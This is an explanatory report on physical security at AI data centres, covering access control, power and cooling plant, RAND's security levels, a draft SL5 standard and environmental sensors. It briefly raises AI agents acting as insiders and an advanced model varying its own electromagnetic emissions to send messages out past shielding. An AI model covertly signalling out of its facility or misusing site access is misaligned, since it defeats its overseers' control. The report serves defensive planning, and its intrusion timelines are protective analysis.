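# Physical Security of AI Data Centres and Network Facilities

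## What is an AI data centre made of, and why does its physical security matter?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses the specialised computers on which companies train and run large artificial intelligence models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and building permits, counts buildings as one data centre when they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres. The term AI compute site also covers the electricity, cooling and data links that the buildings need to operate. A network facility is a building or route that carries data between sites, such as a telephone exchange, an internet exchange, the station where an undersea cable comes ashore, or a run of buried fibre.

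Physical security means keeping unauthorised people away from this equipment and noticing when they reach it. It matters even if hackers are the only concern, because much of the protection in software depends on strangers being unable to open the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls it the foundation for all the other protections. The title refers to a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that runs from SL1 (a developer can resist amateurs) to SL5 (it can resist the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found a lack of established standards and best practices specifically for AI data centres. Their analysis covers only the computing, and leaves the perimeter, the building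 and the power and cooling plant to a separate effort.

### From the fence to the server

A data centre site has a fence, usually with cameras along it, and a gate where guards check identities and vehicles. The boundary also includes the openings a data centre needs for air, water and cable. In 2022 Britain's agencies for physical and cyber security wrote guidance for owners, *Data Centre Security*, which the trade body techUK hosts. The agencies recommend grilles on any vent, duct or drain that a person could fit through, and locks and sensors on the covers of cable pits, which they consider an often overlooked part of the infrastructure.

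New servers enter and failed parts leave through the loading dock, so it is one place where someone could bring in an altered component or remove a stolen one. Beyond the dock, a physical access control system (PACS) governs the doors. It consists of the cards, readers, door controllers and software that determine who may open which door and keep a record of who does. Intrusion alarms use sensors to detect a person in a space, whether or not that person used a card.

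Outside networks enter a data centre through the meet-me room, which Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) describes as the area where telecommunications companies physically connect their equipment. The room is indoors, but the guidance on techUK's site treats it as part of the perimeter because data may pass between networks there without encryption.

The next area is the data hall, the main room, where servers sit in rows of tall cabinets called racks. Where several customers rent space in the same hall, one customer's engineers may work within reach of another's equipment. The operator often has few of its own staff on site, and many of the other people there are cleaners, guards and maintenance contractors from other firms. Any of these people could become an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access others use. Guo and Tomlinson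 extend the idea to AI agents, programs that act on their own inside the site's systems.

Each AI server carries several accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of AI at high speed. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). While a model runs, its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, sit in fast memory beside these chips. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some accelerators offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while the chip works on it, so the machine's operator cannot read it. This comes with attestation, in which the chip produces a signed proof of what it is and what software it is running.

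The server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC works independently of the server's operating system, over a separate management network, and can change start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. Engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA warn that an attacker who compromises these controllers gains lasting access to every system they manage, often in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect.

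### Power, cooling and the computers behind them

Electricity reaches the site at high voltage from the grid or an adjacent power plant. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear routes the power, and power distribution units feed it to the racks. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load until generators start. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker who disables transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster offline. Sabotage may therefore not require entering the data hall, unlike stealing a server.

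Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. In a typical liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to an exchanger, and a second loop takes it to chillers or cooling towers outside. Towers that evaporate water need a lot of it. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that larger facilities use up to 5 million gallons (about 19 million litres) a day, and that most of the water systems serving the main data centre clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff. A site supplied by one of these systems depends on pumps and valves that its operator does not own or guard.

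Computers known as operational technology (OT) run all this plant. OT senses or controls physical equipment, while information technology (IT) covers the computers in offices and the servers. Two OT systems matter most in a data centre. The building management system (BMS) runs the cooling, ventilation and related plant, and data centre infrastructure management (DCIM) software monitors and controls racks, power units and environmental sensors. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists uses of DCIM such as finding a rack with spare capacity and calculating how much power each server needs. The British agencies' questions for owners include whether the BMS connects to customers' networks and whether staff run it from a secure area or from the reception desk. American Security Project is also concerned about where equipment comes from, because operators buy cooling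 controllers, power units and fire-suppression controls from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts typically rely on a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects records from many sources and raises alerts when they match a pattern. The duties that Guo and Tomlinson describe for the SOC of an AI data centre cover users, data and models, but not doors or coolant pumps.

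### The network outside the fence

A data centre with secure fences can still lose its network connections. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* asks owners whether they have physically separate communications routes into the building, because if every cable runs through one trench, digging there could cut them all. The agencies also apply their advice on meet-me rooms to internet exchanges, the buildings where many networks swap traffic, and to the smaller points of presence where a network operator keeps equipment near its customers.

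These outside links now carry training traffic as well as customers' questions and answers, because some AI developers train one model across several sites at once. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can work together in near real time. An eavesdropper on such a route could intercept training traffic, and a break in it could stall machines at both ends. Thiergart and colleagues would require two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, but they leave open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against a state.

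### Theft, tampering and outage

The American Security Project defines a physical attack as using physical access to people, property and equipment to steal, spy or cause localised damage. In a survey it cites, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measured concern rather than incidents, which are harder to count because operators have no general duty to report them.

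**Theft.** In the simplest case, an insider copies a model's weights to a portable drive and walks out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies a thief on the network, who must send the weights out slowly to escape notice. It sets aside the physical insider, who could avoid that delay by loading them onto a USB drive. Insiders can also steal research secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a person can memorise an algorithm or pass it on in conversation, which nobody can do with terabytes of weights. Chips can be stolen too, and Brookings contrasts Nvidia's H100, which is portable enough to smuggle, with the far more awkward Cerebras WSE-3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chip theft as probably much easier to prevent than weight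 theft, since chips have to leave through a gate or dock that guards can watch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that weights are safe, because companies may not report breaches. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

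In **tampering**, the intruder leaves something behind. Someone might alter a server, cable or cooling unit before it reaches the site, so that the operator unknowingly installs a hidden way in. An intruder might also aim to spoil a training run. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without any error being reported. They treat it as a manufacturing fault, but a saboteur would want the same effect, since weeks of computing would yield a subtly worse model with no obvious point of failure.

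**Outage.** In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's four data centres in Strasbourg and damaged another. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, equipment failure caused the fire, which knocked out about 3.6 million websites. An arsonist could have done the same damage, and the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf showed that attackers are willing to target data centres. A training run can recover from an outage if the developer has saved a recent copy of the work, known as a checkpoint, somewhere the damage did not reach.

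### How AI sites differ from other data centres

Lee finds the same five components in both kinds of data centre: computing, storage, networking, power and cooling. They differ in how much value is concentrated in one place and how much slack there is around it.

Much of that value may be in a single set of files, the model's weights. According to IAPS, frontier weights embody investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can easily put them to use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that theft could erase years of a country's technological lead, and that a stolen copy would be free of any constraint its developer had imposed. The size of the weights helps the defender, because terabytes are hard to send out unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose physical limits on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights, though these do little to stop someone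 from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. The weights are also not the only thing worth protecting. The same draft argues that, as AI takes over more of AI research, a growing share of a model's worth will come from the work it does inside the laboratory.

Computing power is also becoming concentrated at a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic share first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment alone. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Adding Epoch's usual allowance of about a fifth for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site would bring New Carlisle's total to roughly 1,240 MW. These are estimates, and Epoch expects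 about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain, though all three are clearly very large. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Fast construction makes AI data centres harder to secure. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that secure construction and specialised hardware take years to plan and that operators cannot retrofit them at short notice. An operator may therefore fix the position of walls, cable routes and plant rooms before anyone decides how strong an attacker the site must withstand. Locations are also changing. Older American data centres cluster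 near cities, but Lee notes that developers are putting new training sites in remote parts of Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, closer to power plants.

Ordinary data centres run websites and email on standard processors, whereas the largest AI sites hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators and rely on liquid cooling, according to Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*. Their racks are dense and hot, which leaves less time to react when coolant stops flowing. Guo and Tomlinson report hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, and a single failure can halt a training run of several weeks. Because failures are so frequent, a deliberate fault can be mistaken for an accidental one. Training also moves enormous volumes of data between machines inside the site, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which makes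 defences that inspect traffic crossing the site's boundary less effective. Someone who attaches a device to the internal network is already past many of those checks.

A destroyed site may be hard to replace. The American Security Project finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so an operator cannot count on renting an equivalent elsewhere. It also estimates that 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, with power the main constraint. Data centres also depend on copper, transformer steel and photonic components (the parts that send data as light), according to *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. A shortage of any of these would slow rebuilding.

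### Incidents that cross the boundary

A cross-boundary incident has a physical cause and a digital effect, or the reverse. In the Strasbourg fire, equipment burned and websites went offline. A less visible case would be a contractor with a valid access card who connects a small device to the management network during a repair. The door record would list an authorised visit, but the device could let someone far away read files weeks later.

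Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) recounts how, in October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and the rising temperatures forced the shops to throw food away. Data centres also depend on networked cooling controls, and the equipment they cool is worth much more than food. American Security Project warns that intruders who control the scheduling of computing jobs at a large AI site could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 MW, enough to risk cascading failures on connected power networks. Some data centres have already disconnected from American grids unexpectedly, which prompted changes in how the industry models, monitors and commissions such large loads.

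Both directions complicate attribution, the work of establishing what happened, whether it was deliberate, who did it and who ordered it. When a data hall overheats, the cause may be a worn pump, a technician's mistake or an intruder in the BMS. Different teams may hold the evidence for each: the facilities staff have the maintenance logs, the guards have the door records and the SOC has the network records.

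## How do gates, doors and guards stop an intruder in time?

The guards' door records start when an employee holds a card to the reader beside a door. The reader sends the card's identifier to a controller, a small computer that usually sits on the protected side of the wall. The controller checks the identifier against a list of which cards may open which doors, and at what hours. If the card is valid for that door at that time, the controller releases the lock, and a contact sensor in the door frame detects whether the door opens and shuts again. The controller then sends the event to the central software of the physical access control system (PACS), which logs the time, the door, the card and the result. Staff issue and cancel cards in the same software. Controllers typically keep their own copy of the list so that doors still work when the network fails, but a card cancelled during a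 failure may keep opening doors until the connection returns.

A door log records which card was used, but not who carried it or how many people went through. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint as well makes a stolen card less useful, but doesn't limit or count the people who go through. Both the log and these checks are reliable only if the door system hasn't been hacked.

Tailgating means following an authorised person through an open door. The usual remedy is an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The inner door stays locked until the outer one has closed and the system or a guard has checked whoever is inside. In the catalogue of security controls on which Thiergart and colleagues build their standard, the vestibule also serves to contain people during the check.

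Vestibules do not stop someone who is authorised to enter, so operators also use two-person rules. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of controls, describes a door that opens only for two authorised people with separate cards, keys or PINs. Once the pair is inside, though, one of them can leave the other alone. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, describes a stricter measure, the no-lone zone, where at least one other person witnesses every action. Two insiders could still work together, so the controls catalogue suggests rotating the people who share the duty.

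### Detection, delay and response

A determined person with tools will eventually get through any door, so the useful measure of a door is how many minutes it delays them. Much of the theory comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The standard textbook is *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) by Garcia, who worked at Sandia until 2010.

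The model has three parts. Detection means that a sensor notices the intruder, the alarm reaches a control room, and someone there judges it to be real. Delay is the time the intruder needs to get through the barriers. Response is the arrival of enough guards to make the intruder stop and deal with them. *Access Delay*, a chapter of the textbook, explains that an operator can rarely keep enough guards to stand beside every asset, so barriers have to hold the intruder until guards arrive.

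Detection has to come before delay. Garcia said in an interview with a trade publication that delay without detection is not effective (Purvis, 2013, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*). If a thick wall has no sensor on it, a burglar can have the whole weekend to cut through.

Guards stop an intruder only if the delay that remains after detection is longer than the time they need to respond. Working backwards from the target, an analyst can find the last sensor for which this still holds, known as the critical detection point. An alarm beyond that point may help an investigation, but it comes too late to prevent anything. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, part of a Sandia training course for people who protect nuclear sites, defines the probability of interruption as the chance that at least one sensor up to the critical detection point catches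 the intruder. If those sensors detect with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, then:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose a data centre has a fence sensor that detects an intruder half the time and a door sensor that does so seven times in ten. The intruder gets past both undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the chance of an alarm in time is 0.85. If the operator adds a very good sensor at the rack, but the intruder needs only two more minutes there and the guards need five to arrive, the chance of an alarm in time is still 0.85.

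The Sandia course gives the example of a saboteur who wants to wreck a pump. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, and the course assumes that each alarm sounds only once the intruder is through the barrier.

| Step | Delay (seconds) | Chance of detection | Seconds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 6 | 0.1 | 308 |
| Outer door | 84 | 0.6 | 224 |
| Wall | 120 | 0.7 | 104 |
| Inner door | 84 | 0.9 | 20 |
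| Pump | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only alarms at the fence and the outer door leave the guards enough time, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, although the best sensors on the route are further in. The course then cuts the guards' response time to 40 seconds, makes the pump take 50 seconds to destroy and raises the outer door sensor's detection probability to 0.9, which together increase the probability of interruption to 0.9973. On its own, the extra 30 seconds at the pump would leave 134 seconds after the wall, just more than the guards need, so the wall's sensor would count and the probability would rise to 0.89. The better sensor on the outer door would give 0.91 by itself. A perfect sensor on the inner door would leave the result at 0.64, because its alarm would come too late.

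A site has many routes to each target, and Matter scores the whole site by its most vulnerable route, assuming that an intruder can find it. An unguarded cable duct can therefore cancel the value of an expensive front gate. The guards must also defeat the intruder once they arrive, so Matter multiplies the probability that they arrive in time by the probability that they then win. If guards who arrive in time win eight times in ten, the 0.85 in the data centre example falls to 0.68.

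These calculations are less exact than they look. The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an insider or a thief with a valid card and PIN may get past every door in the same way. Each detection figure is itself the product of three probabilities: that the sensor detects the intruder, that the alarm gets through and that a person believes it. If a sensor catches nine intruders in ten, every alarm gets through and the person watching recognises two real alarms in three, the probability of detection is 0.6. Delay times are rough too. Sandia's own *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* (2013) criticises the usual practice of adding up task times with little regard to uncertainty, then cutting them to worst cases that are often unrealistic, which makes sites expensive to protect. Even so, slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration's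 *PPS Design* (2025) still teach "delay after detection" as a principle.

Garcia told Purvis that a person can watch up to four screens for about 20 minutes before losing effectiveness, and that cameras are mainly useful for investigating an intrusion afterwards. They are more useful when a sensor triggers first and an operator uses the picture to decide whether the alarm is real. Garcia also said that if a site relies on police who take 20 minutes to arrive, its barriers must hold for longer than that. Developers now put training sites in remote areas, where the police may take longer, so these sites probably need their own guards.

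### Intruders who want to go unnoticed

The Sandia model suits intruders who break in and accept that an alarm will sound, whereas spies and insiders try to avoid setting one off. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, therefore recommends different approaches to forcible and covert attack. Against forcible attack, it advises owners to deter, detect and delay, starting as far out as possible. Against covert attack, it advises putting barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, and it emphasises detection over delay because the attacker measures success differently. It adds that measures close to the asset also help against insiders.

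A site that holds model weights has to detect an intruder quietly and early, and also be able to stop them, because stolen weights keep working after the owner discovers the theft. A stolen codebook is usually useful only while the theft stays secret, since the owner can change the codes. Detecting a theft an hour late would therefore protect a codebook fairly well but the weights hardly at all.

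Copying data takes time, however, which can give guards longer to respond. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, much longer than it takes to damage a rack. The limits on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose slow a thief who copies over the network, but they don't delay a saboteur.

### RAND's five levels

How much protection a site needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. One of its nine categories, unauthorised physical access, has seven entries, ranging from planting a portable device to evading the door system, armed break-in and military takeover. Some of these methods are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device.

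Experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to carry out each attack method. RAND then placed each protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the measure counters. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds in physical security |
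|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a commercial cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, restrictions on visitors and a log of their visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices, tests by hired intruders |
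| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | More guards and digital surveillance, a log of all access, a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Much heavier guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

RAND first counts insiders as a threat at SL3, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A site at SL2 could therefore have guards, locks and visitor logs but little defence against its own technicians. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence matters here, as in the Sandia formula, because eight doors that accept the same stolen card amount to one layer.

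RAND's levels measure only how well a site protects its model weights from theft, not how well it protects the model's integrity or availability. A site could therefore score well and still be exposed to sabotage, such as someone cutting its power or setting fire to its cooling plant.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Their views varied widely on the feasibility of physical intrusion, much more than on ordinary hacking. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND judged in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

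### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026, aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together AI laboratories, data centre companies and government specialists.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. Unlike RAND's levels, the draft covers sabotage as well as theft, so it is meant to protect the integrity and availability of a developer's most important models and research as well as their secrecy.

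The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain any system with network access to protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A building can contain both. A Red Zone follows ICD 705, the American directive for the sealed rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. Pipes, ducts and cables may pass through the barrier only if it stays intact around them, which will be hard to achieve in a liquid-cooled data hall because it needs a lot of pipe.

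The draft calls for layers outside the Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach it. This applies the Sandia principle to the site plan, and the draft advises considering it when choosing the site. Intrusion alarms must cover every entry point and detect movement inside the zone. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers and nobody is there. Weights on a running server cannot be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to be the relevant one for a data hall.

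*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military manual, gives a sample timeline of an intrusion. The intruder climbs a fence in about nine seconds, crosses open ground, breaks through an outer door in one to two minutes and a hardened inner door in two to four, then works inside for three minutes. The whole intrusion takes 8 minutes and 39 seconds. If each door takes the middle of its range, the intruder still needs six minutes after breaking the outer door, so guards who are alerted then and need five minutes would arrive in time. If the first alarm comes after the inner door is broken, only three minutes remain and the same guards would be late. Guards who need 15 minutes would be late even if the alarm sounded at the fence, unless something else, such as the locked container, added delay.

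Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, checks for more than one proof of identity, and sensors that detect tailgating. Only staff at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, must be escorted continuously by someone from the highest level, and their activity must be logged.

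Working electronics give off faint radio signals and disturb the power supply in ways that can reveal what they are processing. Governments call the protection against this TEMPEST. The draft's emissions rules require shielding around the Red Zone, conditioned power and wired equipment only. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, a ten-billionfold cut in power. One concern is that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to send messages out. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified environments, so few commercial builders are likely to have encountered such a rule before.

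### What the draft would cost, and what it leaves open

The draft doesn't include a cost estimate, but its staffing rule alone is demanding. Keeping two people in a Red Zone at all times means covering 336 hours a week, which takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. At a large AI site, where hardware fails every day, they would also spend much of their time escorting repair staff.

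Timing is a harder constraint than money. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the walls, shielding and vestibules already exist. IAPS also finds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start. A developer therefore has to commit before its models are valuable enough to justify SL5, and a company that doubts they will become that valuable has a reason to wait.

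Vetting is the weakest part of the plan, as Thiergart and colleagues largely concede in their draft. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the employer checks it against sources that private companies can legally consult. Those at the top two levels are also interviewed, and people with the highest access are screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest substitute for a government clearance that companies can feasibly build. They leave open whether it is good enough against a state, which has the money and patience to recruit or place an insider. They also ask how far employers may monitor staff under the stricter privacy laws of California and Illinois.

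In a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, called the US government clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which employs many technical staff who are not US citizens and whom it cannot replace. Most leading engineers also would not agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, so the draft allows Red Zones in city offices, under the same rules. The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting, because a state would need to recruit two people at one site.

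It is also unsettled which parts of ICD 705 an AI site needs. Thiergart and colleagues say this depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, theft of research ideas and a model acting on its own. Soundproofing, for example, protects research ideas far more than weights. The draft also leaves open how much shielding each rack needs, whether the most sensitive systems require a separate rack, room or building, and how to keep Red Zones apart when they share power, cooling and fire suppression. A saboteur who reached these shared systems could affect several zones without entering any of them.

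Under the draft, the developer's own security chief or site security manager certifies each facility, and nobody outside the company would check the result, whereas government bodies accredit the rooms that ICD 705 was written for. The draft lists the lack of an outside check among its open questions. It seems to be one of the more serious ones, because a manager under pressure to open a site would be certifying their own work.

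### The British approach, and where developers stand

The British guidance sets no levels or response times. The summary for senior leaders, which NPSA wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that no single approach fits every data centre and advises owners to work from their own risk assessment. Its advice on meet-me rooms is more concrete and includes screening, searches on entry and exit, rack protection and the destruction of old equipment. Customers may not be allowed to inspect these arrangements, but should receive assurances about them during tendering.

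Some of NPSA's advice covers risks that a scale of attackers can miss. It warns that someone could avoid the checks at the door by passing material out of a secure area through a small duct, and recommends a mesh to prevent this. It also asks builders to keep sensitive design details off public planning portals, since research groups such as Epoch AI already use building permits to track AI sites. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) asks whether the operator and customers of a shared hall have agreed what to do during a fire, a power cut or maintenance, when normal access rules may not apply.

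When the guidance first came out, Data Center Dynamics' *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance* predicted that experienced operators would find it too general to be very useful. That criticism is fair if the operator wants a specification. The guidance can be adapted to a small operator that would never need a Red Zone, but two owners could follow it faithfully and end up with very different buildings. RAND's levels address that problem by giving developers, customers and governments a common measure, but a company working through the list may overlook a weakness specific to its own site.

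Developers have been slower to adopt a common measure for themselves. RAND found in 2024 that their voluntary safety policies, which tie the protection a model needs to its capabilities, did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. The estimate was informal, based on contact with the companies, which do not publish their levels. It covered their overall security rather than their buildings specifically. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation found that developers and operators still had to treat AI sites like traditional data centres or improvise their own controls.

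Shared standards are being developed. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft, although contributors do not necessarily endorse it. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a RAND standard for SL3 alongside the SL5 work. SL3 is the more immediate goal for most developers, and RAND's benchmark for it includes hiring people to try to break into the facility. The results of such a test would be better evidence of a site's security than the level its owner claims.

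## What do environmental sensors tell an operator, and when are they wrong?

Environmental sensors detect changes in a site's air, coolant, electricity and machinery, whatever the cause, whereas door contacts and intrusion alarms detect people. Operators install environmental sensors mainly to catch faults, but they can also detect the effects of someone closing a valve or opening a server, though a single reading rarely shows whether a person was responsible.

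### What the sensors measure

Temperature sensors sit in the air around the racks, in the coolant pipes and inside the chips. Their readings rise in the same way whether a fan fails, a pump slows or someone changes the cooling settings. A sensor near a cold-air vent can read several degrees below the temperature of the air entering the servers at the top of a rack.

Humidity sensors warn operators of damp air, which leaves water on cold pipes, and of very dry air, which lets static electricity build up. Most of them measure relative humidity, the moisture in the air as a share of the most it could hold at that temperature. The reading therefore changes with temperature. If air at 24 °C and 50% relative humidity warms to 30 °C, the reading drops to about 35%, although the air has lost no water.

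Liquid-cooled halls also have flow meters and pressure sensors in the coolant loops. Flow falls when a pump stops, a filter clogs or somebody closes a valve. Leak detectors are often cables that run under the pipes and change electrical resistance when wet. They detect a slow drip that barely affects the flow, but water spilled by a cleaner also sets them off.

Suction smoke detectors give early warning by using a fan to draw air through pipes from many points in a room into a chamber, where a light beam picks up smoke too thin to see. Ordinary optical detectors on the ceiling respond only once smoke reaches them. Dust or generator exhaust can trigger both kinds, and a blocked pipe makes a suction detector less sensitive. In many buildings a fire alarm also releases door locks so that people can get out, so guards need to watch the exits even when they suspect a false alarm.

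Operators commonly keep the air pressure in a data hall slightly higher than outside to keep dust out. A drop in pressure can mean a failed fan or a propped-open door, so pressure readings are a rough check on the door contacts.

Power meters record voltage, current, frequency and distortion, which can show early signs of trouble in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the backup batteries and their converters. At an AI site, these readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains that accelerators produce fast, correlated swings in power demand, and that converters and loads can interact to cause oscillations across a facility or the grid. A small spying device drawing 5 watts would add 0.004% to the load of a 120-kilowatt rack, too little to notice among these swings.

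Vibration sensors on pumps and generators pick up worn bearings, and on a wall or cabinet they can pick up drilling. Passing lorries also set them off. Many servers have a switch under the lid that records when someone opens the case. Where hardware fails every day, technicians open cases often, so this record is of little use until someone compares it with the repair orders. The switch also doesn't detect anyone who uses a port on the outside of the case.

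### How quickly a dense rack overheats

Loss of coolant flow leaves the least time to react. As an illustration, suppose that a rack draws 120 kilowatts and that its chips, metal and trapped coolant together have the heat capacity of 50 kg of water. Warming 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules. If the flow stops and no heat escapes:

warming rate = 120,000 ÷ (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.57 °C per second

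The rack warms by 20 °C in about 35 seconds. A 10-kilowatt rack with the same heat capacity would take seven minutes. The chips would overheat sooner than this average suggests, because the heat starts in them and takes time to spread.

Nobody can investigate an alarm in 35 seconds, so the servers need automatic protection from overheating. Each chip measures its own temperature and throttles, or slows down, as it nears its limit. A slower chip does less work and gives off less heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip or the whole server switches off.

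Suppose that in the example, throttling starts after the first 10 °C of warming and halves the heat. The next 10 °C then takes 35 seconds instead of 17, so the rack has warmed by 20 °C after about 52 seconds. Throttling therefore gains only a little time unless a backup pump starts. Switching the rack off protects the hardware but stops the training run, and the developer loses the work since the last checkpoint.

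*Fusion Intelligence for Digital Twinning AI Data Centers* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators often keep accelerators more than 85% busy to cover the hardware's cost, which leaves little spare capacity when something fails.

### From the sensor to the screen

A temperature sensor in a coolant pipe typically produces a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens it, a converter turns it into a number, and a nearby controller corrects that number for known errors. The controller immediately uses the result to adjust pumps and valves. Separately, the building management system (BMS) collects the latest value from the controller at intervals, stores it, compares it with an alarm limit and updates the operator's screen.

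Readings from racks and power units usually go to the data centre infrastructure management (DCIM) software instead, and chip temperatures go through the server's management controller. An operator may therefore have to reconstruct what happened to one rack from three systems, whose clocks may differ.

Averaging over time hides short events. If the rack in the example warms by 20 °C in the last 35 seconds of a five-minute period, the five-minute average rises by only about 1.2 °C. Averaging across a room has a similar effect, since one rack that is 20 °C too hot raises the average for a row of 20 racks by only 1 °C.

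Delay can be just as misleading. A BMS that collects readings once a minute might take one just before the coolant stops and the next after the rack has switched off. Many systems also wait until a reading has stayed above its limit for some time before sounding an alarm, because operators soon ignore alarms that go off at every brief spike.

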